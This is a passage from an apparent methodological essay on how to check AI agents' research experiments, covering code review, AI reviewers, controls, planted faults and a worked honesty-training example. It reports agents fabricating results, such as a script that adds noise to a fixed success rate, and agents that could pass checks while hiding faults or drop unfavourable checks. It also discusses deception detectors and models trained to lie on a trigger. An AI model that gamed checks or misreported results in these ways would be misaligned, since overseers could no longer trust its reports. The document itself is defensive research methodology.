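*PreFlect* tells the model to report at most two critical errors, and only ones that would make the task fail. That limit suits an agent that just needs to finish a task, but the errors that matter most here are the ones that let it finish with a wrong answer. EFCOG's method of setting priorities may be more suitable. Each participant puts about three sticky notes on the risks that worry them most. This avoids multiplying ranks, although several copies of one model shouldn't count as independent voters.

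Some checks take much more work than others. Counting unreadable answers uses outputs the agent has already stored, so there is little reason to leave it out even if the failure seems unlikely. Retraining with scrambled labels takes another run, so the team should save such checks for failures that would overturn the main claim. Whoever selects the checks should do so before seeing any results and keep a record of the ones they reject. Otherwise an agent could drop the check for the failure it was most likely to find.

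## What code review finds and misses

Once a team has listed likely faults, someone has to check the agent's work for them. Software teams usually rely on code review, in which programmers other than the author read a change before it goes into use. Researchers have studied code review for fifty years, mostly with human reviewers and ordinary software. Some of their experiments, which tested whether reviewers find more faults when they know what to look for, are the closest human evidence on registered checks.

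### What human reviewers find

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the formal inspections that IBM used. Everyone on a team of about four people first studies a checklist and a ranking of the kinds of errors that recent inspections found. The team then meets for no more than two hours at a time. One member explains the code piece by piece while the others look for errors, which the team records without stopping to fix them.

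Inspections of a 4,439-statement COBOL program at the insurer Aetna found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing then found another 8 per thousand, and six months of use revealed no more, so the inspections had found 82% of the known errors. That figure comes from a single program and excludes any errors that nobody noticed.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) compared reading code with running it. In the study, 32 professional programmers and 42 students used three methods to look for faults in four small programs, which had a total of 34 known faults. In code reading, people worked out what each small piece of a program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they ran the program on inputs chosen from the specification. In structural testing, they chose inputs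 that would execute every statement.

The professionals found the most faults by reading, and found them faster. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing, while in the other the three methods did not differ. Reading was better at finding faults in how parts of a program pass data to each other, and functional testing was better at finding faults in the order of operations. Code readers also estimated most accurately what share of the faults they had found, and functional testers least accurately. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, a NASA report, also reports that reading found the most errors at the lowest cost. But Basili and Selby tested their professionals partly at NASA, so the report may well describe the same experiment.

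Most teams now use a lighter form of review, in which colleagues comment on a change online instead of meeting. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied this at Microsoft in 2013 and found that people wanted reviews mainly to catch defects, but only a small share of comments were about defects, and those mostly concerned minor slips in logic. In a 2009 study of industrial and student reviews, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius found that about three quarters of the defects reviewers raised did not affect the software's visible behavior and only made the code harder to understand or change.

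Readable code matters much less in an experiment that an agent runs once than in a product that people will maintain for years. A reviewer can therefore make many sensible comments on an experiment's code and still do little to establish whether the reported number is right.

### Whether naming a fault helps reviewers find it

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. The code had two security faults. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file if a database error occurred, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break. Each reviewer randomly received one of four sets of instructions.

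| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the unsafe algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-question checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-question checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Only one of the 33 reviewers who weren't told to look for security problems noticed the password in the log, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about this problem. A one-sentence instruction to look for security problems raised the share of faults reviewers found from 12% to 54%. Braz and colleagues describe this as an eightfold increase in probability, but eight is the odds ratio. The probability rose a little more than fourfold.

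The checklists made no measurable difference beyond that. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since the tailored list's true effect on finding the unsafe algorithm could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points worse to 28 points better. But it shows that naming a fault doesn't guarantee a reviewer will find it. The tailored list covered both faults, and 22 of the 41 people who used it still missed the password in the log.

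Some reviewers ignored the list or read it only after they had finished. Others, including one who judged MD5 a good choice, didn't know enough to answer its questions. A language model's training data probably contains enough about MD5 to prevent that mistake, but it may contain much less about how a new honesty benchmark can go wrong.

Braz and colleagues summarize earlier studies of checklists, which had mixed results. In one experiment, students found more problems and raised half as many false alarms when they used a checklist. Three other experiments found no significant difference between reviewers with and without a checklist.

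One of those three was by Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. Forty-eight graduate students, in teams of three, inspected documents that specified what a piece of software should do. Some teams had no guidance and some had a checklist. The rest followed scenarios, a more demanding method that gave each member a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types. The scenario teams found the most faults, while the checklist teams did no better than the teams with no guidance. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with professionals and got a similar result.

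A scenario covers fewer faults than a checklist and gives the reviewer steps to follow instead of questions to answer. None of these studies compared a scenario with a plain instruction to look for the same faults, so it is hard to say how much the steps help.

The registered check for the honesty experiment is more like a scenario than a checklist, because it specifies what to count and which counts would defeat the claim. A distracted reviewer can easily tick a box beside "Does the script handle unreadable answers correctly?", but can't report the counts without either counting or making them up.

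Naming faults may also help while someone is writing the code. In a study by Alena Naiakshina and colleagues, none of the 20 students given an ordinary programming task stored passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 explicitly told to make their solution secure achieved at least some security. A team could similarly show an agent the list of failures before it writes the experiment. But an agent under pressure to score well could then write code that passes the checks and still has the underlying fault.

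### Whether a list hides the faults that are not on it

A reviewer looking for listed faults might miss an obvious unlisted one. The scenario experiment is the best evidence against this worry, because reviewers who followed a scenario were no worse than the others at finding faults outside it. But those reviewers were students reading requirements documents, and a reviewer can make many more kinds of mistakes with research code.

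Braz and colleagues' study can't settle the question because they deliberately removed other problems from the code under review. Their results do show that reviewers without a list also focus on some things and miss others. Reviewers who were given no security instruction and missed the password most often said they had been concentrating on something else. One had been looking at the code's structure and readability, which is also what most comments in ordinary reviews seem to be about.

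A reviewer who sees that an experiment has passed twenty registered checks may assume that it is sound and read the rest less carefully. To guard against this, a team can have reviewers study the code and outputs before they see the list of checks. With AI reviewers, the team can also run one session with the list and another without it. If the reviewer without the list finds a fault that the other missed, the team can add the fault to its library and has some evidence that the list is narrowing attention.

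### How much AI reviewers miss

Agents4Science 2025, a conference for AI-authored research, also used AI reviewers. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, measured how many faults those reviewers missed. (This is not the Chen team that ran Anthropic's August study.) In their tool, FabScore, a coding agent lists every numerical result in a paper and compares each one with the code and logs. If the comparison is inconclusive, the agent runs the code. The team calls any mismatch a fabrication, even if a bug caused it, so the term is closer in meaning to "spurious success" than to "fraud".

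One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal. Its evaluation script produced this figure by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, not by counting successful attempts. A reviewer who read only the paper would have seen a plausible success rate and margin of error.

The team examined 54 papers from the conference and found mismatches in 38 of them, including 16 of the 27 accepted papers. The AI reviewers had raised concerns about 142 of the 1,027 mismatched claims, or 13.8%.

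| Mismatch | Number found by FabScore | Share the AI reviewers also flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The code uses different data from the data the paper describes | 27 | 51.9% |
| The code runs a different experiment | 883 | 10.2% |
| The results differ from those in the logs or a rerun | 117 | 32.5% |

The reviewers mostly caught papers that contradicted themselves. Of the 49 reviews that flagged at least one of these claims, only two (4.1%) did so because the code did not match the text.

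The 13.8% is a rate per claim, not per fault. One script with invented values can invalidate a whole table, so a few bad papers could account for many of the 1,027 claims. The rate also depends on another AI model's judgment of whether each review covered each claim. Even so, the reviewers clearly missed most of what was wrong with the experiments.

FabScore also misses a good deal. The team tested it on 30 papers from several sources and had human experts check everything it reported. With Claude Code as the coding agent, the experts confirmed 142 of 144 reported mismatches. With Codex, they confirmed a smaller share, 270 of 337, but nearly twice as many mismatches. If the two agents divided the papers into claims the same way, Claude Code must have missed at least 128 mismatches that Codex found.

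The team chose Claude Code for its main analysis because they wanted few false accusations, which makes sense when judging other people's papers. A team checking its own experiment should probably accept more false alarms in order to catch more faults, since a false alarm takes little time to dismiss and a missed fault can invalidate the result.

### Whether opening the files helps

Fei and colleagues compared two AI judges on the 50 runs their experts had labelled. One judge read only the transcript of a run, in a single pass, and found 63.5% of the failure patterns the experts had found. The other could also open the code, data and logs and run its own programs, and it found 80.7%. Of the tool-using judge's reports, 15% were false alarms, compared with 30% for the transcript-only judge.

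Fei and colleagues credit the files for the improvement, but the second judge had other advantages. It had to cover every stage of the research under a fixed rubric and cite a file, log line or exact number for each problem. A separate program rejected shallow analyses and made the judge redo them. Given how much a single instruction helped human reviewers, the rubric might explain a large part of the gain. An experiment that gave both judges the same rubric could separate its effect from that of the files.

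The FabScore comparison has the same weakness, because the conference reviewers had to assess whole papers while FabScore's agent only had to look for mismatches. Still, whatever their instructions, reviewers could not have found the invented success rate without opening the script. Finding faults like that one requires file access, however much or little access helps on average.

*FARS* (2026) also shows why a reviewer needs the files. It describes an automated research system whose developers considered existing AI reviewers unsuited to detecting fabricated content. They had human experts review the system's papers and separately checked the papers against their source files. FabScore found mismatches in only 0.4% of the claims it checked from this system, the lowest rate of any source. One of the system's papers claimed an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but the system's own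 results file recorded 2.2, a figure that was not in the paper.

### Whether several AI reviewers are better than one

Adding reviewers is an obvious remedy for missed faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Points that only AI reviewers raised were correct 81.8% of the time, so an AI reviewer can contribute valid points that a human panel misses.

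A second or third AI reviewer adds less than another human would, because AI reviewers repeat each other more. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on most of the parts of a paper that a human panel did, but matched only 46.3% of the humans' specific criticisms.

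These figures fit what Bowkis and colleagues expect, which is that AI systems will make correlated errors, and they suggest that three AI approvals should count for less than three human ones. They don't prove that AI reviewers share blind spots, because we would expect some of this agreement from competent reviewers who find the same real faults.

People who have received AI reviews also see them as a supplement. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of authors and reviewers at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that tried out AI reviews. Respondents rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, and 53.9% found them useful. But 49.4% thought the AI review had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey measured opinions, not detection rates, but it does suggest that a review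 can seem thorough to people who also believe it missed something.

### The load on human reviewers

AI agents also produce more code than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its proposed changes as AI-authored. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

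The company coped partly by doing more human review, but mostly by moving review to AI. The share of changes that AI reviewed grew from 19% to 84%. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Since the total number of changes had roughly tripled, the number that no human reviewed must have risen about ninefold.

This had no obvious effect on quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects. The AI reviewers may have caught what human reviewers would have caught, but the study did not test this.

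The formal inspections that Fagan described would be even harder to sustain. At his rates of about 125 lines of code an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting, a 500-line experiment would take four people more than seven hours each, or about 29 hours in total. The agents in Anthropic's August study trained a model in half an hour. Even before AI wrote code, Porter, Siy and Votta noted in *A Review of Software Inspections* (1995) that everyone agreed inspections worked but that their economics were uncertain.

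Reviewers will have to choose which code to read, and He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. In an alignment project, reviewers should read the scoring script first. An hour spent reviewing a script shared by a hundred methods protects a hundred times as many results as an hour spent on one method's training code.

### Code that runs and gives a wrong number

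Reviewers of product software can compare the code with a specification, and Fagan defined errors partly as departures from the specification. The honesty script met its specification, so a careful reader using Basili and Selby's method would have approved it. To catch the fault, the reader would have had to doubt that the specified score measures honesty, and few of the reviewers in these studies had any reason to question a specification.

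People also have later chances to notice a mistake in product software. A bug that reviewers miss may crash the program or annoy a customer. Fagan could calculate that inspections caught 82% of known errors only because testing caught others, and the count of reversed changes by He and colleagues relied on similar feedback. An experiment with a faulty scoring script usually finishes without crashing, and nobody reverses a result that looks good.

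AI research systems have little to replace this feedback. Ding and colleagues identified nine systems that ran a closed research loop, in which the results of one experiment feed into the next. Seven closed the loop only through mechanical reruns, and no system built on a language model had demonstrated external validation of its results inside the loop.

When no later feedback will reveal the faults that reviewers miss, a team can estimate how many they miss by planting some, as Braz and colleagues did. If an AI reviewer finds only six of ten faults planted in old experiments, its approval of a new experiment is weak evidence that the experiment is sound. The planted faults should include bad measures as well as bad code, because a reviewer may be good at finding one and poor at finding the other.

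Reviewers also need to look beyond the code. The Duke team's reversed labels were in its data, and the agents that searched for significant results left finished programs that contained no errors. In the honesty experiment, reading some of the answers would have been the quickest way to find the fault. After training, the script counted 150 answers as honest, but 72 of them were unreadable. A reviewer who picked ten of the 150 at random would have found about five unreadable ones.

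## Designing a check that can fail

Reading ten of the answers that the honesty script had counted as honest would almost certainly have exposed the script's fault. An agent could also have listed rerunning the script as a check, but that would only have returned 75% again, so it couldn't have changed anyone's mind.

A check is informative only if it would probably fail when the flaw is present and probably pass when it is absent. The chance of failing when the flaw is present determines the check's severity. The chance of passing when the flaw is absent matters just as much, because a check that fails every experiment is as useless as one that passes them all.

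Suppose 30% of an agent's experiments have a certain flaw. A check catches the flaw 80% of the time and wrongly fails 10% of sound experiments. Out of 1,000 experiments, 60 of the 300 flawed ones pass, as do 630 of the 700 sound ones. So about 9% of the experiments that pass (60 out of 690) are flawed.

| What the experiment has passed | Flawed experiments that pass, of 300 | Sound experiments that pass, of 700 | Chance that a passing experiment is flawed |
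|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| A check that catches 80% of flaws | 60 | 630 | 9% |
| A check that catches 20% of flaws | 240 | 630 | 28% |
| Two independent checks that each catch 80% | 12 | 567 | 2% |
| The 80% check and a copy of it | 60 | 630 | 9% |

Passing the weak check barely changes the odds that an experiment is flawed, so a report can list several weak checks that its experiment passed and still tell readers little about whether the result is sound. Failing the weak check is more informative, since 60 of the 130 experiments that fail it (46%) are flawed. A second strong check helps a lot if it catches flawed experiments that the first one misses, but not at all if it misses the same ones.

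Researchers seldom know these rates, but they can estimate them by planting faults. Suppose an AI reviewer finds six out of ten planted faults and wrongly fails 10% of sound experiments. If an experiment had a 30% chance of containing a flaw before review, it has a 16% chance after the reviewer approves it.

Some checks have almost no power to detect the failure they test for. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Zihan Chen, Yiming Zhang and colleagues trained some models on a benchmark's training questions and others directly on its test questions, the most extreme leak possible. The two groups got nearly the same scores, so a check for suspiciously high scores would have missed the leak.

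### Kinds of check

| Kind | What the researcher does | Result that reveals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | Runs the experiment on a case with a known effect | It finds nothing |
| Negative control | Runs the experiment on a case with no effect | It finds something |
| Planted fault | Puts a known fault into the code, data or answers | The reviewer or test misses it |
| Shuffled labels | Repeats the training or analysis with scrambled labels | The result survives |
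| Fresh seeds | Repeats the training or scoring with new random choices | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Rebuilt baseline | Measures the starting model again with suitable settings | The starting score rises |
| Reimplementation | Writes new code from the written method alone | The new code gives a different result |
| Blinded analysis | Hides which model produced which output until the judgements are final | The difference disappears |

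The best-known use of such controls in interpretability tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that led a model to its classification. Researchers often judged these maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained model's weights with random ones and redrew the maps. They also trained models on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what the model learned should change in both cases.

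Maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed when the model's weights became random. They had looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the check.

Three years later, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp passed this version, highlighting the right object and giving a visibly different map for a random model. One possible reason is that a correct map of a picture with only one object looks much like an outline of that object, so the original test could fail a method that works. Failing a control is therefore strong evidence about a method only on the kind of data the control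 used.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) applied both kinds of control to a newer tool. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. For a positive control, the researchers built artificial activity from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the activity's variance.

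As a negative control, researchers froze part of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest on a real language model. The partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones. A good score on these measures is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something real. The result doesn't prove that normal autoencoders find nothing real, because the unfrozen parts could still learn.

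*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many more cases in which a method finds an explanation inside a random network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of places searched. The paper recommends comparing each finding with the result of the same analysis on a randomized network, but calls this a low bar. A finding can pass this test and still be only one of several incompatible explanations that fit equally well.

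Fresh seeds are simpler, but researchers often use too few. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) scored nine models on mathematics benchmarks with 20 seeds each. The standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 15 points, and was largest on the small benchmarks. AIME'24, for example, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

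Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME'24 score by up to eight points. A five-point gap between a reimplementation's score and the original on 30 questions is therefore weak evidence of a bug.

The chance of a flaw before any check also varies between fields. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than ordinary numerical methods. Sixty of the papers (79%) used weak baselines, understating how well the ordinary methods performed. If weak baselines are that common, a result that passes the 80% check still has a 45% chance of having one.

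### When a negative control finds something

In 2025, Shao and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random during training. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the model should not have improved. But the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. Only about eight of the 29 points depended on rewarding the right answers. Without the random-reward control, a researcher would probably have attributed all 29 points to the correct rewards.

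Several faults may have contributed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model's training data included MATH-500, so they gave it the first 60% of each problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, a model from another family. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains. That fits the leak explanation well, although long arithmetic is a narrower skill than the one MATH-500 tests.

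Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the random-reward paper was one of the papers that understated the untrained model's score, so part of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this for a benchmark without leaks, where accuracy rose slightly on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

The training algorithm may also have been biased. As a simple negative control, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave several algorithms a choice between two equally good options, so an unbiased algorithm should clearly favour neither. A standard algorithm showed no preference, but GRPO, which Wu and colleagues used, shifted the model towards whichever option it already favoured.

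*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that random rewards can sometimes make a model's existing ability easier to use. In that case the control has a real effect, and researchers should compare their method with the control instead of with zero.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, made this comparison while trying to stop a Llama model from fabricating answers. The experiment adjusted the model's internal activity along directions associated with deception. Of 29 fabricated answers, one such direction turned 28 honest (97%) and another turned 25 honest (86%). Random directions of the same strength did so 35% of the time, so a good part of the apparent success did not depend on the direction's link to deception. The difference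 is still large, though the sample is small.

A control is most useful when it resembles the real case in everything except the property of interest. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) looked for a sign of deception inside small models that had learned to give wrong answers after a trigger. As a control, Nyoma trained a second model to give the same wrong answers without first learning the right ones. An honest model would have been a poor control, because any difference could have come from the wrong answers rather than the deception. The proposed signal was more than twice as strong in the deceptive model as in the control, so wrong answers alone could not explain it.

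Researchers can also use controls to test an agent. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, gave a coding agent 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent rated its answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times on a version with every column shuffled, which removed any relationship for it to find. They also varied details that should not matter, such as column names and hints about the expected answer. As a positive control, they planted relationships of known strength and confirmed that the agent's ratings usually rose as the relationship got stronger.

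They report that a positive conclusion was not well supported in six of the 11 datasets. But in five of those six, the agent had leaned towards no on average, so the control had no positive conclusion to overturn. The sixth, on California schools, is more worrying because the agent leaned towards yes, with an average rating of 55.8, but its ratings overlapped considerably with those it gave to shuffled data.

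### Planted faults and blinding

Planted faults measure a check's detection rate accurately only if they resemble real ones. In alignment research, the planted fault is often a model that researchers have trained to misbehave. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a team that had hoped to test its detectors this way but became less optimistic about the approach. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's behavior without changing its beliefs, so it may teach a habit of saying false things instead of strategic deception. A detector that catches 90% of these models might catch far fewer of those that deceive strategically.

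*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results depend strongly on how the model learned the planted behaviour. To learn how often a detector really catches a fault, a team should therefore plant that fault in several ways and report the lowest detection rate as well as the average. The paper left sparse autoencoders out of its main results because they produced too much noise on prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour.

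Blinding keeps people's expectations from biasing what they see. In an alignment experiment, a harness can mix answers from the trained and untrained models, remove the labels, and reveal them only after the graders have finished. This takes little effort, although a distinctive style may still show graders which answers came from the trained model.

It also makes sense to blind the people who check a reviewer. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers by AI agents, notes that nearly all the evidence about unreliable agent reports comes from expert reviewers or a single AI judge. It compares verdicts on individual numbers with blinded human labels and with the verdicts of a second, separately configured judge, and describes itself as the first known study to do either.

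### A worked example

In this invented experiment, an agent trains a model to deceive less. The benchmark has 500 questions. As in MASK, a judge model marks an answer given under pressure as deceptive if it contradicts the answer the model gives consistently when asked neutrally. The failure rate is the share of all 500 pressured answers that the judge marks as deceptive. Before training, the agent registers five checks.

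| Failure | Test | The check fails if | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answers scored as honest | Count unreadable answers before and after training | They rise by more than a tenth of the fall in deceptive answers | The agent counts every extra unreadable answer as deceptive |
| Leaked test items | Test both models on 200 questions that people write after the training data is final | The failure rate falls by less than three-quarters as much as on the benchmark | The agent reports only the result on the new questions |
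| A lucky seed | Retrain with five new seeds and include every run | The average fall is less than three-quarters of the original fall | The agent reports the new average instead |
| A judge swayed by style | Rewrite 100 deceptive answers in the trained model's tone without changing their content | The judge marks fewer than 90 as deceptive | People grade a blinded sample, and the agent reports their figure |
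| Lost capability mistaken for honesty | Count the questions on which the model gives a consistent neutral answer | The number falls by more than 25 | The agent limits its claim to questions with a consistent answer before and after training, and reports the loss |

The check on unreadable answers has a close precedent in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which counts an answer as misaligned only if it is both harmful and coherent. As the researchers strengthened an intervention that made a model misaligned, its misalignment rate rose, then fell only because its text became incoherent.

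A threshold based on rewritten answers would be more useful for the judge than one based on general agreement with people. Ren and colleagues found that their automated honesty grading agreed with hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. Luikham's judge agreed with a human on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings. If the preregistered check required 95% agreement, sound experiments would probably fail it. Judging errors that are equally common before and after training do less harm here than a judge that becomes more lenient when the trained model sounds candid. The rewritten answers test for that leniency.

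The check on lost capability is necessary because a model cannot contradict a belief it doesn't consistently hold. Ren and colleagues found that larger models give consistent answers more often, so training that damages a model could lower its lying rate by making it less consistent.

The agent then trains the model. Deceptive answers fall from 200 to 60, which takes the failure rate from 40% to 12%.

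- Unreadable answers rise from 10 to 16. The limit was an increase of 14, so the check passes.
- On the new questions, the failure rate falls by 24 points, from 38% to 14%. The required fall was 21 points, so the check passes.
- The five new seeds give failure rates of 11%, 12%, 13%, 14% and 15%. The average fall is 27 points, and the check passes.
- The judge marks 94 of the 100 rewritten answers as deceptive, and the check passes.
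- The number of questions with a consistent neutral answer falls from 450 to 350. The limit was a fall of 25, so the check fails.

The failed check tells the agent which questions to separate.

| Consistent neutral answer | Questions | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 350 | 140 | 60 |
| Only before training | 100 | 60 | 0 |
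| Neither before nor after | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 200 | 60 |

Of the 140 deceptive answers that disappeared, 60 were on questions for which the model no longer had a consistent answer to contradict, so the scoring rule could not count any answer to those questions as deceptive.

The agent can write that deception fell from 40% to 17% on the 350 questions with a consistent neutral answer before and after training, and that the model stopped answering another 100 questions consistently. It may no longer write that its method cut deception from 40% to 12%. The drop to 17% is still a substantial improvement, but the model became much less reliable. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would have lied about the other 100 questions if it had kept its beliefs.

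Without a registered consequence, the agent could have kept the 12% figure and mentioned the lost answers under limitations. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), a study of agents that manage computer systems, also registered consequences before making three comparisons. The work would continue if two were significant, continue in limited form if the results were mixed, and change direction if nothing was found. The paper acknowledges that such rules sometimes lead to weaker claims than the data could support under a framing chosen afterwards.

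### Thresholds without a basis

The 21-point threshold is one of the easier ones in the example to justify. With 200 new questions, the measured fall has a standard deviation of a little over 4 points due to chance. If the method works just as well on new questions, the true fall is 28 points, and the measured fall will be below 21 about 5% of the time. If a leak produced half of the original fall, the true fall is only 14 points, and the check will catch the leak about 93% of the time. With 50 new questions, the check would fail a sound method roughly a fifth of the time, and would miss a leak of this size about as often. The agent can do this calculation before training.

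The limit of 25 lost answers depends on someone's judgment of how much damage is acceptable, because no similar calculation produces it. A user who needs a reliable model may choose a stricter limit than a researcher testing an early idea.

Rewolinski and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their shuffled data. They required the overlap between the agent's ratings of real and shuffled data to be below 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The schools dataset failed with an overlap of 0.28. They describe the threshold as the user's choice, which is fair, but a limit of 0.3 would have passed the schools dataset, and a limit of 0.1 would have failed a mortgage dataset that scored 0.102.

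If a threshold has no firm basis, the researcher should say so in the plan and give the measured value beside the threshold in the report, so that readers can apply their own limit. If possible, the researcher should also run the check on a few old experiments known to be sound or flawed and see which threshold separates them. An agent should not make up a precise-looking number just because the harness requires one.

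### Checks that share an assumption

The arithmetic for two strong checks assumed that they miss different experiments. In the worked example, the new questions and the new seeds rely on the same judge. If the trained model's tone fools the judge, it will probably do so on the original questions, the new questions and all five new seeds, and the results would agree only because they share an error. The check on the judge should therefore come first, and people should confirm that the rewritten answers are still deceptive.

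Nyoma's deception research has a similar problem. A detector trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, was tested on lies about others, such as science and history, and all six such comparisons gave perfect scores. But every lie came from the same role-playing prompt, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. As Nyoma acknowledges, the detector may have learned to recognize the prompt. Because all six comparisons share this weakness, they are hardly more reassuring than one. A single test with a different kind of prompt would be more informative than a test on another subject.

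Shortcuts passed an out-of-distribution test in the weak-to-strong study because the new questions kept the feature that the shortcuts exploited. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) raises a related concern that AI judges may agree because of surface features of the text. To find shared assumptions, a researcher can list what each check takes for granted, such as the judge, prompt format or baseline. Any item that appears under several checks needs its own check.

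### Failures nobody listed

Suppose the 30% chance of a flaw is made up of a 20% chance of a listed flaw and a 10% chance of an unlisted one. If the checks catch every listed flaw and never flag a sound experiment, 12.5% of the experiments that pass will still be flawed.

A broad negative control can reduce this remainder. In the worked example, the agent could train another copy of the model for the same length of time on unrelated text in the same format. The failure rate should stay near 40%. If it fell to 30%, 10 of the 28 points might have nothing to do with the agent's method, even if nobody could explain them. As the random rewards showed, the control might have a real effect of its own, so the agent should report the difference between the two runs.

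This control would still miss a fault that affects only the real method, such as a tone the model learns only from that training. So a few people should also read raw answers and look for anything odd.

### Claims that must survive refutation

In April 2026, Fa and Culjak proposed a general rule, the falsification-first standard, based on this kind of testing. When an agent helps produce a claim from existing data, the claim should have to survive targeted attempts to refute it. An agent would propose other explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn the conclusion if it came from, say, a measurement error or an arbitrary choice in the analysis. Journals would require code that reviewers can run and encourage reviewers to have an agent attack the main claim.

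Their main argument is that agents make it easier for researchers to try to refute their own results. Scientists have long known that they should do this, but doing it properly took time they could have spent writing another paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no time or money, it can attempt a refutation just as easily, so researchers have less excuse for leaving it out.

This is convincing for work on existing data. Alignment experiments often need new training runs, which take more compute, but running five new seeds at half an hour each is still practical. Fa and Culjak argue that reanalysis cannot replace an experiment designed to separate competing explanations, and they would treat an agent's claim as a hypothesis until such an experiment supports it. Alignment agents have an advantage here because they can often run that experiment by training another model, whereas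 a biology agent may need a laboratory.

A weakness of the proposal is that a critic agent told to break a claim could break a sound one by settling on a less precise analysis. In the proposal's own demonstration, the agent told to find no link between vitamin D and depression succeeded this way. Suppose 30% of claims are flawed, and a critic breaks 90% of those but also 60% of the sound ones. A claim it breaks then has only a 39% chance of being flawed. Fa and Culjak have not tested how often critics break sound claims, though the standard depends heavily on that rate.

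The critic should therefore register its tests too, including the result that would count as a refutation. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) describes an agent that works roughly this way. The agent gives each explanation a next step and a predicted result. Only a result that contradicts the prediction counts as a refutation, and the agent drops an explanation after two refutations. Before the agent takes a step, a separate model call checks whether the result is already known and which explanations the step could tell apart. If it couldn't tell any apart, the call suggests a better step.

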